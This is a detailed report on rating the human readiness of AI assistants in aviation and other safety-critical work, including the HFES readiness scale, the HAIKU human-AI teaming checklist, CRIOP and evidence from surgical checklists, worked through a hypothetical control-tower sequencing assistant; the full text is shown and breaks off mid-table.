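Suppose the developers have connected the sequence assistant to a realistic simulator, run it on the airport's recorded traffic and found that it orders aircraft well. That puts the technology at TRL 6. To assess human readiness, they have shown pictures of the strips to colleagues and students, modelled the controller's workload, and compared veto windows of 10, 15 and 20 seconds. The specialists are satisfied with the results, which puts the assistant at HRL 4.

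The developers know a good deal about the order the assistant proposes, but very little about how a working controller will respond to it. No controller from outside the project has yet tried to stop a bad change while handling traffic.

HFES provides a matrix that converts such gaps into a level of risk. The part that matters for the tower is below.

| | TRL 5 | TRL 6 | TRL 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
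| HRL 4 | Medium | High | Very high |
| HRL 5 | Low | Medium | High |
| HRL 6 | Low | Low | High |

The tower's risk is high according to the draft's matrix. The draft's text is stricter. From TRL 6 onwards, it treats a lag of one level as high risk and a lag of two or more as very high. Under either reading, the tower should not move to TRL 7 yet. "Risk" here covers both the project's success and its users' safety. The draft bases the ratings on the approaching design freeze rather than on accident data, so "high" does not correspond to any particular chance of a collision.

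To reach HRL 5, the developers need a working prototype of the display and some controllers who had no part in designing it. Suppose the requirement from HRL 3 was that controllers stop 95% of bad changes. Twelve controllers each work through part of a busy hour. The assistant makes ten bad changes in each session, 120 in total. The results in this table are illustrative.

| When the change appeared | Bad changes | Stopped in time | Missed |
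|---|---|---|---|
| During a radio call | 30 | 16 (53%) | 14 |
| At other times | 90 | 86 (96%) | 4 |
| Total | 120 | 102 (85%) | 18 |

The assistant fails the requirement because controllers miss nearly half the changes when they are on the radio, although they meet the target the rest of the time. Lengthening the veto window would help only if the window outlasted the radio call. The developers might instead pause the countdown whenever the controller is transmitting, or drop the silence rule and require a key press. Either option would change how the controller and the assistant divide the work, so specialists would have to review that division again at this level before the developers repeated the test.

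HRL 6 calls for testing across the full range of situations. Controllers with different amounts of experience would work whole simulated shifts, with go-arounds, a closed runway and a failure of the assistant at the worst moment. The developers would finalise the written procedures and collect objective measurements as well as opinions. They would also try out the system that will be used to report human factors problems after launch. HFES suggests deliberately inducing errors to see whether the reporting system traces them to the right cause. This is a good test because an investigator can easily write "controller error" when the real fault is a display that the controller could not read in time.

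If the project installs the assistant in a working tower anyway, the technology moves to TRL 7 while human readiness stays at 4, and the risk becomes very high. The radio problem remains, but the developers have now essentially frozen the design. HFES cites estimates from the 1990s that a change costs up to 60 to 100 times as much once the design is final. A software fix today may well cost less than that, but a new display still needs fresh tests, new training and approval.

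Managers will therefore be tempted to fix the problem by telling controllers to watch the strips during radio calls. This is easy to do, but it relies on controllers' attention when they have the least to spare. The draft favors designing problems out while changes are still easy, but the scale doesn't force a project to wait, so a manager can read "very high" and still proceed.

Better planning could have avoided the gap. In software projects, human factors work can safely run one or two levels ahead of the technology, because specialists can test with prototypes and stand-ins. The tower's developers could have had a person simulate the neural network and send changes to the strips before the real one worked. Human factors work can't stay ahead through the final levels, because HRL 7 and above require operational hardware and software.

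### Who uses the scale

In *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, the Pentagon's research and engineering office announced in August 2025 that the US Department of Defense had adopted the standard. One of its engineering directors said the department previously had no way to quantify the maturity of this work and communicate it to equipment buyers. The announcement does not set a minimum level that a system must reach before soldiers use it.

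The US Army had already applied the scale to its software for directing artillery and other fire support. In *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design*, Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield present this programme as a success. Savage-Knepshield led the human factors work on it, and two of the three had helped write the standard, so this is an account by insiders. The three acknowledge that further research could clarify the exact benefits.

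The FAA also contributed to the scale through an employee who sat on the committee that drafted the standard. There is less published experience with the scale outside defence, including in aviation and shipping. In Norwegian oil and gas, human factors reviews of control rooms have more commonly used CRIOP, a method that combines checklists with scenario analysis.

### Do different assessors reach the same level?

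No published study appears to show how often independent assessors give the same system the same human readiness level. Salazar and colleagues describe a small test that comes closest, but they report no results. Members of the working group, which then had nearly 30 people, each read about a past project with a known human factors problem. Working alone, they picked the first question on the scale that would have detected the problem. The researchers then compared these choices with the answer of an expert who knew the case.

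Even a good result would have left the main question open, because participants were matching a question to a problem they already knew about. An assessor in a real project has to find the problem first. The working group's evidence that the scale is useful has the same weakness, because it also came from past cases with known outcomes. Some of the early questions are so broad that they would fit almost any failure, such as the draft's HRL 1 question about whether the project has identified potential key human performance issues and risks.

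The choice of statistic matters too. Salazar and colleagues used an agreement index called r<sub>wg</sub>, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). In its usual form, it is

r<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − s²/σ²

where s² is the variance of the assessors' ratings and σ² is the variance to expect if they chose at random. For nine equally likely levels, σ² is about 6.67. Suppose five assessors rate the tower's assistant 4, 4, 4, 5 and 6 (again, illustrative figures). The variance is 0.8, so the index is 0.88, which looks like strong agreement. But at TRL 6, the matrix gives high risk for HRL 4, medium for HRL 5 and low for HRL 6, so the five assessors would be giving the airport three different messages. A useful study would have several teams rate the same systems independently, and would report how often they differed by enough to change a decision.

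It is feasible to test how reliable human readiness ratings are. *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale* describes a pilot study of a modified technology scale that tested whether different raters agreed and whether the same person rated consistently on two occasions. Until somebody does the same for human readiness, an operator can have two specialists rate the system separately and discuss each question on which they differ, since the disagreements will probably be more informative than the final number.

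### When the AI changes after the rating

Proposals to use the scale for AI have mostly kept the nine levels and added guidance on applying them. See argues that the questions already suit human-machine teaming because they are generic and several concern the division of work. *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* (Steelman and Handley, 2021) gives examples of evaluation activities for automated driving.

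A harder problem is that an AI system can change after specialists have rated it. Suppose the tower's assistant has reached HRL 9, and the developers then retrain its neural network on a year of new traffic. Its average accuracy improves, but its mistakes shift from slow propeller aircraft, which controllers had learned to watch, to heavy jets. The system behaved differently when controllers tested it for levels 5 to 8, so the assistant has arguably dropped to a lower level despite the technical improvement.

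The standard has no rule for moving a system down a level. Under the draft, a system stays at HRL 9 as long as it is in use, while specialists monitor it and resolve new problems. An upgrade typically counts as a new development project. HFES gives the example of a helmet-mounted display for military pilots that has reached level 9 and is due to get better optics and display more information. The upgraded display goes through all nine levels again, starting at HRL 1, where specialists ask whether the extra information might overload the pilot. They interview pilots who use the current version, test the new one in simulators and finally try it in operations. They can reuse earlier analyses, which makes each level faster.

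A rating effectively applies to one version of a system and one use of it, so a new version or use needs a new rating. In another of HFES's examples, engineers adapt an existing robot to crawl over aircraft and look for metal fatigue. The robot is fairly mature as a technology, but its human readiness is much lower because nobody has yet studied how inspectors would work with it. By the same logic, an assistant rated HRL 9 at one airport should not keep that rating at another with different traffic and differently trained controllers.

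This answer works well for a helmet that gets new optics every few years, but poorly for frequent retraining. If a full pass through the levels took eight months and the developers retrained the network every three months, no version would reach HRL 9 before the next one replaced it. For software that developers build in small pieces, the draft lets a project report the share of the system at each level, for example 30% at HRL 6 and 20% at HRL 5. That works when a new feature leaves the rest of the software unchanged, but retraining can alter the assistant's behaviour in any traffic situation, so there may be no part that could keep its old level.

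The draft also doesn't specify how small a change must be not to need a repeat evaluation. Under the draft, specialists are to be consulted whenever somebody proposes an upgrade, but a network that keeps learning in service changes without anyone proposing it. Handley and colleagues sensibly recommend revisiting the levels to check early assumptions, but they don't say when.

An airport can make the standard's approach workable by controlling how often the network changes. It can prevent the network from learning in service, record the version number beside every rating, and accept new versions only as often as specialists can evaluate them. Levels 1 to 3 may then need little more than a review of the existing documents. Most of the effort should go into repeating the tests with controllers, using bad changes of the kind the new version makes.

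## What a checklist for human-AI teamwork asks and how it is answered

An assessment checklist lists each answer separately with a reason, whereas a human readiness level reduces dozens of yes/no answers to one number. From the checklist, a manager can see, for example, that controllers understand the display but that nobody has tested the veto during a radio call. HAIKU, the European project that developed the tower's sequence assistant, produced one of the more detailed checklists for human-AI teams. Barry Kirwan, a human factors specialist at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, presents it in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*.

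### The eight areas of the HAIKU set

The table gives the number of questions in each area, a shortened example, and the stage of development at which the area starts to matter most. Kirwan warns that the boundaries between stages are not clear-cut.

| Area | Questions | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do end users take part in identifying hazards? | From the first concept |
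| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Can the person reject a task that the AI assigns? | TRL 1–2 |
| Sense-making | 44 | Can the person see which data the AI ignored? | TRL 3–4, with some decisions earlier |
| Communication | 21 | Does the AI avoid mimicking human emotions? | TRL 3–4 |
| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled staff to recover if the AI fails? | TRL 3–4 |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Have users seen the AI give wrong advice in simulator training? | TRL 5–6 |
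| Competencies and training | 18 | Does the AI create new licensing requirements? | TRL 7 |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Do users think that introducing the AI is a good idea? | TRL 7–9, but staffing earlier |

Sense-making is the largest area because it covers both what is happening and why. It includes the AI's explanations, how far a person can rely on its information, and what the person and the AI do in an emergency.

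Kirwan (2025) gives the total as 165 questions, but the numbers listed for the subcategories add up to 167. The article prints only a sample of 43 questions, which is too few to settle the total. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) counted 160 questions in nine areas in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. A difference of two questions hardly affects safety, but an assessor who reports that a system meets "140 of 165" should attach the list, since another assessor may be using a different version.

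Only 51 of the questions overlap with EASA's guidance. Many of the others cover matters a regulator might leave to the employer, such as staffing, pay and whether the job is still worth doing. Kirwan includes them because they affect whether people accept the technology and, indirectly, how well they catch its errors.

### Where the questions came from

Kirwan reviewed about seventy years of human factors research and worked out what each theory implied for AI. For instance, Bainbridge's work on the ironies of automation led to a question about whether a person has enough information to take over safely when the AI unexpectedly hands back control. Research on automation bias found that people can look at contradictory evidence without taking it in, which contributed to a question about whether the AI gives uncertainty estimates on request. Accident models in which several barriers have to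 fail at once support a question about displays that bypass the AI and let a person check the true state of the system independently.

Kirwan combined these ideas with existing requirements for cockpits and air traffic control, and put the result into language that designers could use. He acknowledges that the choice of theories was somewhat subjective. It drew on four decades of work in aviation, nuclear power and petrochemicals. Many questions also come from several theories at once, so nobody can check that the list is complete by going through the theories one by one.

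Engineers normally write requirements as statements about what a system shall do. The preprint of *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* gives three reasons for using questions instead: the set is meant to help designers rather than certify products, nobody yet knows the best way to meet many of the requirements, and questions encourage more creative answers. Using questions is reasonable for a prototype, but it leaves the set with few thresholds. For example, one question is whether information arrives "in a timely fashion" for the person to weigh it. In a control tower, that could mean five seconds or fifty, and the team has to choose a figure before it can give a useful answer.

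### Choosing and answering the questions

A human factors specialist leads the review. Kirwan and colleagues list the other members as the design owner, one or more of the AI's developers, and one or more operational users who have tried the system in a simulation or mock-up. For each question, the team enters yes, no, "not applicable" (N/A) or "to be decided" (TBD), with a written justification. In practice, teams also use mixed entries such as "Y/N" when part of the answer is still open.

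The stage of development determines how many questions the team can answer. At TRL 1–2, the team mostly has to decide who will be in charge and how the person and the AI will interact. At TRL 3–6, prototypes exist and the answers can still change the design, so Kirwan regards these as the critical stages. Teams usually leave training and organisational questions until the design is stable, although staffing is worth considering early because a dispute over jobs can stop a project. After launch, monitoring matters most in the first six to twelve months.

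Placing a system at a stage also takes some judgement. The January 2025 preprint put another HAIKU tool, which analyses safety data for an airport, at TRL 8, but the journal article three months later put it at TRL 7.

Kirwan allows an early project to mark a whole area as TBD or as "not applicable, for now". It would be safer to keep the two apart, because a team has to come back to a TBD but can forget an N/A. If the tower assistant has no microphone or camera, the team can drop the 11 questions on speech and gestures unless somebody adds either device. It can postpone the 18 questions on competencies and training but can't drop them. The team should therefore record the fact that makes a question irrelevant when it marks an N/A, and the stage by which it will answer when it marks a TBD.

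In the real review of the sequence assistant, one question was whether anyone had evaluated fatigue from sustained work with the AI. The team entered N/A, with the reason "No sustained performance required". But controllers would use the assistant shift after shift, and each change starts a countdown that they have to notice. TBD would have been the better answer, followed by a test over whole simulated shifts.

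### Does EU law rule out language models?

The HAIKU set excludes large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Kirwan, the EU AI Act currently rules them out for safety-critical systems because they hallucinate, or produce plausible fabrications.

The Act contains no such rule. It prohibits particular uses of AI, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, but does not bar any type of model from safety-critical work. For high-risk systems, it sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight, among other things. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, summarise the oversight duty as designing the system so that people can monitor it and intervene. In civil aviation the Act applies largely indirectly, by obliging the European Commission to take these requirements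 into account when it writes aviation rules. Kirwan's source for the ban is a European Parliament web page from 2023, the year before the Act became law.

A language model might well have difficulty meeting the requirements in a control tower, but its developers would have to show with evidence that it meets them, as with any other system. So a review team can't use the Act as a reason to enter N/A. If the tower's developers added a language model to explain each change in a sentence, the questions about misunderstandings and sensitivity to context would apply. The team would also need new questions, such as how often the explanation doesn't match the real reason for the change.

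### What happened when design teams used the questions

Between December 2023 and January 2025, design teams for three HAIKU prototypes worked through the checklist, typically taking a full day each. The first session, which the preprint describes in most detail, took place at the French civil aviation university ENAC in Toulouse. It concerned an assistant for a pilot flying alone who has been startled, for example by a lightning strike. Startle can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. The assistant detects it from signals such as heart rate and skin conductance, tracks the pilot's eyes, and highlights the instrument the pilot should look at.

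The session raised 27 issues for the designers to consider or test in the next round of simulations. They included how the display shows whether the assistant is on, whether its prompts could interfere with other alarms, and how the pilot can follow the prompts while keeping an overview of the emergency. The designers also took up spoken prompts and workload measurements. Many of the questions on training and organisational readiness had no answer yet.

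It is hard to tell how many of these improvements came from the questions. Five pilots had flown with the assistant in a simulator shortly before the session. They had already said that the red highlighting was too strong, suggested a voice to back it up, and noticed that the assistant sometimes stayed on when it should have switched itself off. The review helped the team collect such complaints and decide what to do about them, but a good debriefing might have produced much the same list.

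A one-day session also leaves little time to examine evidence. With 165 questions in eight hours, the team has just under three minutes for each, including discussion. Some questions take only seconds because they don't apply, but that still doesn't leave enough time to read a test report for each of the others. The specialist who leads the review therefore has to collect the evidence beforehand, or the justifications will mostly record what the participants believe.

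Kirwan and colleagues report that the team assessing the sequence assistant answered yes when asked whether alerts gain the controller's attention, because "the alert is pretty clear". The team also answered yes when asked whether the display makes it clear that the situation behind an alert has been resolved, because arrows appear on the strips when the order changes. However, it added that some participants had missed the arrows in the first simulation. Under the silence rule, a controller who misses an arrow may let a change through without knowing about it, so the second answer should have been "no" or, at best, "to be decided".

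The design teams found the process useful and even provocative, and Kirwan concludes that the question set seems fit for purpose. The evidence for this is thin. No comparison group reviewed the same prototypes without the questions, and nobody measured whether the resulting changes made the systems safer. Kirwan both developed the questions and reported on their use, and the teams that praised them belonged to the same research project. A fairer test would give one team the questions and another the same time for open discussion, and count how many of the problems each team found also appeared in later simulations.

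HAIKU's final reports might answer some of these doubts. The project ended on 31 August 2025, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, its entry in TRIMIS, the EU's transport research database. A page with the same title in CORDIS, the EU's general research database, lists a second validation report and a report on validating the project's approach to safety, human factors and security. The entries describe what these reports cover but give no findings. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* covers the project only up to February 2024 and mainly describes work in progress. The 2025 article is therefore still the main public account of how the questions performed.

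### Older methods: CRIOP and the MITRE guide

Oil companies faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they had to judge whether offshore control rooms would cope in a crisis. Norsk Hydro, Saga and Elf supported a project that led to the first version of the CRIOP method in 1990. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which is published by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF. Assessors have also used the method beyond oil platforms, including on an autonomous ferry in Stockholm.

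CRIOP's checklists cover "work as imagined", the work as designers expect it and procedures describe it. Their topics include alarms, room layout, job organisation and training. The assessors then take a group of operators, designers and managers through specific scenarios to explore "work as done", the way people actually cope with time pressure, missing information and awkward equipment. The workshop takes two to five days, and the whole analysis usually takes 10 to 30 working days. This is much longer than one HAIKU question session, though that session is only part of a longer process.

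Scenarios reveal problems that a list of general questions can easily miss. Kirwan and colleagues also used them to assess the sequence assistant. They drew a step-by-step diagram of what the controller and the software each do, then considered what could disrupt those steps. In one scenario, the connection between the assistant and the screen fails, so the controller sees an old order with no sign that it is old. In another, aircraft from a flying school arrive unannounced and without electronic strips, so the controller has to create the strips by hand and work out how to fit the aircraft into the sequence. In a third, the order changes while one controller is handing over to another, which led the researchers to recommend adding a short briefing on the assistant to the handover checklist.

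The 2025 revision of CRIOP added 50 questions on human-AI collaboration, with the same eight areas as HAIKU. Kirwan wrote these too, so the similarity is not independent support for the HAIKU set. Some of the 50 are improvements. One is whether at least one display shows the system's status from inputs that the AI has not filtered, which an assessor can check by looking. Another is whether the AI can act when the operator does nothing in a hazardous, time-critical situation, which is directly relevant to the silence rule. The appendix repeats the mistaken claim about the AI Act, but it includes a few questions on language models, mainly for office work. It describes itself as preliminary and recommends a review within one to two years. Its statement that language models have no reasoning capability is already out of date.

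Johnsen and colleagues advise against working through all of CRIOP. They offer a shortlist of ten key activities and recommend that project managers and human factors experts choose further questions for each case. They also suggest that a language model could help select the questions, provided that people check the result. Efficiency and quality reportedly improved in pilot tests, but the handbook gives no figures. Whoever checks the selection should look at what the model left out, because a missing question is harder to spot than a wrong answer.

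Companies have used CRIOP for thirty-five years, which shows that they find it practical but not how many accidents it has prevented. The handbook includes a graph of falling collisions and injuries on offshore supply ships, where crews, managers and regulators had set up a joint working group on safety. The graph supports bringing such people together, which CRIOP also does, rather than the checklist itself.

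The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, published in 2018 by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, is used earlier, before there is a design to review. It gives developers interview questions for operators, organised by themes such as observability, predictability and calibrated trust, and helps them turn the answers into requirements. For the tower, a developer might use it to find out how controllers notice that a colleague's plan has changed. A HAIKU review would later check whether the assistant's display makes a change of plan as easy to notice.

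### Writing an item that people can answer

The published answers show that a good checklist question covers one matter, has an observable answer, and specifies where the evidence should come from.

HAIKU's question on trust breaks the rule that each question should deal with one matter. It covers both whether people trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether they have been taught to recognise its malfunctions. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* answers yes, but its justification says that the pilots and controllers "were not taught how to recognize aberrant IA behaviour" (IA stands for intelligent assistant). The yes fits only the first half, so anyone who counts the answers without reading the justifications will conclude that the training exists. Another question covers edge cases, biased data and deliberately poisoned data together, although an AI system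 could be robust against one of these and very weak against the others.

An answer is observable if two assessors watching the same test would agree on it. One HAIKU question is whether the display supports the user's awareness so that human and AI stay "on the same page". Most people would agree that this is desirable, but they could disagree about whether a given display achieves it. An established way to make this observable is to pause a simulation, hide the screen, and ask the controller what is happening and what will happen next. The item could then read, "When the simulation stops just after a change, can controllers name the next two aircraft to use the runway?"

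Naming the source of evidence means deciding in advance what would count as evidence. For an alert, the source might be simulator logs of how quickly controllers responded. Otherwise, the team can accept whatever is available, such as a developer's opinion that the alert is clear. The source should also fit the stage of development. A sketch and an interview may be enough at TRL 2, but not at TRL 6.

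It also helps if yes is always the favourable answer. One HAIKU question is whether any roles are new or suppressed, and the answer for the startle assistant is yes because the concept removes one of the two pilots. The preprint summarises that review in a chart that shows yes answers in green and non-compliance in red, so the loss of a pilot would count as a success. A better question would be, "Has the team shown that the remaining pilot can do every task of the removed role?"

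Splitting questions makes the list longer, and a team with one day couldn't use a list of 300 precise items. A sensible compromise is to split a question only if its parts could have different answers and the difference would matter. An item on whether the text is readable and uncluttered can stay whole, because a designer would probably fix both problems together.

### Five questions for the tower assistant

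Suppose the tower project has finished the simulator test in which twelve controllers faced 120 bad changes. The review team now answers five questions that are adapted from items in the HAIKU set or follow up on them. The results in the table are illustrative.

| Question | A weak reason for "yes" | Evidence that would support "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did working controllers help to identify hazards? | Controllers came to the workshop | Minutes showing which hazards they raised and what the designers did about each | Yes. Three controllers raised eight hazards, and the designers responded to all of them in writing |
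| 2. Can controllers stop bad changes in time, even during radio calls? | There is a veto key | Simulator logs of deliberate errors, with separate results for radio calls | No. They stopped 102 of 120, but only 16 of 30 during radio calls. The target was 95% |
| 3. Do controllers notice that the order has changed? | An arrow appears on the strip | Pauses just after a change, when controllers name the next two aircraft from memory | Yes. They were right in 46 of 48 pauses, including 11 of 12 during radio calls. The target was 90% |
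| 4. Do controllers notice when the assistant loses its connection? | The screen shows a warning | Unannounced disconnections, timed until the controller reports the fault | Yes, for this stage. All twelve noticed within the 20-second limit |
| 5. After training, can controllers recognise the assistant's typical mistakes? | The airport will provide a course | A test with recorded examples of good and bad orders | TBD. The course does not exist yet. The team will answer before TRL 7 |

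The first question is the easiest to answer badly, because attendance is simple to prove but is weak evidence of influence. In HAIKU, controllers who had used the assistant in simulations took part in the hazard study, and the minutes would show whether their participation changed anything. The answer can still be yes if the designers rejected one of the eight hazards, as long as they gave a reason the controllers can challenge.

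The team should enter "no" for the second question because of the radio calls, even if every controller in the room says the veto key works. Only a quarter of the bad changes in the test appeared during a call, but the proportion could be higher in service. The controllers in HAIKU's trials said they would probably use the assistant when their workload was high, which is also when they are likely to spend more time on the radio.

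The third answer helps to explain the second. If controllers usually know about the change but still fail to stop it during a call, they need more time or a different rule about silence, and a brighter arrow will achieve little. A single question about whether controllers "can detect and correct the AI's errors" would not have shown which of the two they struggle with. The evidence is fairly weak because there were only twelve pauses during calls, and a controller who expects pauses may watch the strips more closely than usual.

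How much time controllers need also depends on what they have to work out. The real assistant offers one line of explanation because controllers have so little time to accept or reject its advice. Johnsen and Park note that people in a crisis can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. Vetoing a change is a much smaller task, but a controller who wants to know why the order has changed before rejecting it will need longer than one who rejects it immediately.

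The fourth answer is yes, but the evidence supports only a limited claim. If twelve out of twelve controllers notice a fault, the true share who would miss it could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for deciding whether to continue with simulator trials, but it would be poor evidence for live traffic, where an old order on the screen could lead a controller to clear an aircraft for take-off into a gap that no longer exists. The entry should therefore give the number of trials as well as the "yes", so that a later reviewer can see how much more testing the next stage requires.

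The answer to the fifth question is "to be decided" for now, because the developers are still changing the assistant and its typical mistakes may change too. The entry should name the person responsible for the course and the software version that the examples will come from. If there is still no course when the airport is ready to install the assistant in a working tower, the answer becomes "no".

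## Why checklists suit an early stage, and where they mislead

A project can use an assessment checklist even though a new human-AI team has almost no accident record, no agreed measure of its teamwork, and a design that changes every few weeks. A checklist also passes on what earlier generations learned about people and machines, is easy to repeat, and gives engineers, controllers and managers the same list to debate. Some of these advantages depend on having the right people fill in the answers.

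### The case for starting with a checklist

Incident data on human-AI teams are scarce. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) looked at aviation concepts in which people and machines would interact like a human team, such as airliners with a single pilot and drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft. None had entered service. Even a system in service would produce incident data slowly. Suppose an assistant causes one serious sequencing error in every 100,000 landings and take-offs (an illustrative figure). A tower that handles 600 a day would see one error about every five and a half months, and ten in about four and a half years. By then the developers would have retrained the network many times.

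The shortage of incidents rules out only methods that need an accident record, so it is a reason to start with something other than statistics, but not specifically with a checklist. Simulator trials and hazard analysis don't need an accident record either, and a checklist is just the cheapest of these options.

The lack of agreed measures only partly justifies using a checklist. In *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, a brief on a June 2024 workshop with Australian defence staff, companies and academics, Zena Assaad attributes the slow move from theory to practice partly to the lack of consensus about what trust means and how to capture it. A checklist lets a team start anyway, because people can answer yes or no and give a reason without first settling on a scale. But someone still has to decide what counts as a yes. A checklist can reveal that a project has no target,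 but it can't supply one like the tower's target of stopping 95% of bad changes, which came from the project's own requirements.

The best reason to use a checklist early is that the design is still changing. A team can ask the same question about a sketch, a prototype and a finished product, and compare the answers. If the developers replace the arrow on the strip with a sound, only some of the answers need redoing. Suppose five people need a day to answer all 165 questions in the HAIKU set, and the change affects 40 of them. Repeating those 40 would take a little over one person-day instead of five. The danger is that the team copies last month's answers instead, which is even quicker and produces a checklist that looks the same.

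Human factors knowledge in a checklist reaches the design only if someone on the project understands it. For example, a checklist might include a question about whether controllers could take over if the AI assistant failed. An engineer might answer yes because the manual mode works, while a human factors specialist would want to know when each controller last used it.

Another European project, SafeTeam, tried to help people who have no specialist to turn to. Its *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) takes them through three phases: describing the existing system and its tasks, deciding which tasks the person and the automation should each do, and assessing the risks of the resulting design. The guiding tool is hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into smaller and smaller steps. Someone who has done this can at least base their answers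 on a description of the job. The developers refined the framework on two of the project's own use cases, which doesn't show whether a novice using it would spot what a specialist would.

A shared checklist helps people from different trades only if they understand its terms the same way. To a software engineer, "failure" may mean that the program has stopped, while a controller may worry more about an assistant that keeps running and shows a plausible but wrong order. Assaad sensibly recommends agreeing on a vocabulary for each setting, but this won't help if the controllers stay quiet while the engineers talk. A simple remedy is to have each person write down an answer before the discussion starts, so that the review picks up any disagreement between them.

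### Letting risk decide how hard to look

A list of 165 questions can make every question look equally important. Assaad's *A risk-based trust framework for assuring the humans in human-machine teaming* (2024) starts from risk instead. It is meant to support risk assessments for human-machine teams and has two main parts. One captures risks that arise from people's trust in the system. The other sets measures to keep that trust calibrated, or in line with what the system can do. These measures are aimed at the people in the team and apply when an organisation puts the system into use.

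The focus is on people because how much they trust a system affects the decisions they make when working with it. Assaad considers people at least as important as the machine in making such a team trustworthy. The workshop brief covers both too little trust and too much.

Assaad's summary of the framework refers to risk assessment but not to checklists, maturity levels or safety management systems (SMS). The framework would fit most naturally into the risk management part of an SMS. It applies at the implementation phase, when the design is largely settled, so it is not evidence for early checklists. A checklist could still use its principle that the size of a risk should determine how much scrutiny it gets.

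In discussing regulation, Assaad suggests that a risk-based approach may also be a good way to manage trust, since regulators already match their demands to the risk. The brief also warns that a blanket approach to everything labelled "AI" would be disproportionate for many systems.

In the tower, the two kinds of misplaced trust require different amounts of evidence. A controller who trusts the assistant too much may let a bad change through, and two aircraft could then need the runway at once. The review team should demand simulator logs before it accepts a yes on the checklist question about excessive trust. A controller who trusts the assistant too little will veto good changes, which mostly wastes time, so interviews and a count of vetoes may be enough at first. The team should investigate further if the unnecessary vetoes distract controllers from the traffic.

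Asking controllers whether they trust the assistant would not settle much. Assaad points out in *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?* that trust is subjective and people experience it differently. Two controllers who both answer "yes" might behave quite differently when an arrow appears. It is better to look at what they do, especially whether they stop the bad changes and leave the good ones alone.

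The workshop brief also describes something close to a maturity grade for cars. ANCAP, an independent organisation in Australia and New Zealand, publishes safety ratings that no law requires. Assaad credits these ratings with raising the safety of new cars, because manufacturers compete for good ratings and buyers understand them. This is an encouraging precedent for voluntary grading, but it supports grades based on tests much more than grades based on a questionnaire, because ANCAP crashes cars to produce its ratings.

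### What checklists achieved in surgery

Nobody has measured whether assessment checklists for human-AI teams prevent accidents. The best-known evidence on checklists concerns action checklists in operating theatres, where two large studies reached quite different results.

Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, followed patients at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams introduced a 19-item checklist, which they went through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records to compare the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the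 three months after.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths almost halved in the eight hospitals, but in Ontario neither difference was statistically significant. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. That range is compatible with anything from a drop of a fifth to a slight rise, but not with a halving.

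Part of the explanation may be that Ontario's patients were already much less likely to die, which left less to improve. The way the hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part, and local teams trained the staff and collected the data. Ontario's hospitals were under pressure from the province, which made them publish how often they used the checklist. They reported very high rates, but a hospital can report using the checklist even if nobody listened when it was read out.

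Neither study had a control group of hospitals without a checklist, so other changes over the same months could have affected either result. The smaller study is also based on few deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after. But it did find a plausible mechanism. Teams carried out a full set of six basic safety steps, including giving antibiotics on time, for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after.

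These numbers don't carry over to assessment checklists. A surgical team that finds it has forgotten the antibiotics can give them within a minute, but a review team that finds controllers missing vetoes has to persuade somebody to redesign the assistant, and the review helps only if the redesign happens and works. Surgeons also repeat the list with every patient, so researchers can compare thousands of outcomes, while an airport might review its assistant six times in total.

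A careless answer can also have longer-lasting effects here than in surgery, where it affects one patient and the team starts afresh with the next. If a review team wrongly answers that controllers can stop bad changes, the airport may rely on that answer for years.

The lesson from Ontario about reported use does apply here, because it concerns how people behave when an authority counts completed forms. An airport that reports "100% of checklist items answered" has shown about as little as a hospital that reports 100% compliance. It would learn more by counting the design changes that followed from a "no" answer, although that count would also become uninformative if managers began to reward it.

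### What a "yes" leaves out

People can fill in a checklist honestly and still come away too confident. *CEDAR-42001* is a method for finding out how much support there is behind each yes. It builds on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, which has a good deal in common with an SMS. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, turned the standard's requirements into 159 audit questions. An assessor first decides whether the organisation conforms on each question. The assessor then scores the practice behind the answer from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

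- traceability, meaning that records link decisions and evidence to the requirement
- operationalisation, meaning that people consistently do what the document describes
- monitoring of whether the practice works
- improvement when it doesn't
- integration across the parts of the system, from the sensors to the human supervisors.

Surve and colleagues tried this on Meridian Robotics, an invented company that runs a fleet of mobile robots. Of the 159 items, 143 (89.9%) conformed. They then counted how many of the 143 reached "high assurance" under their main rule and under four alternatives.

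| Rule for high assurance | Conforming items that met it |
|---|---|
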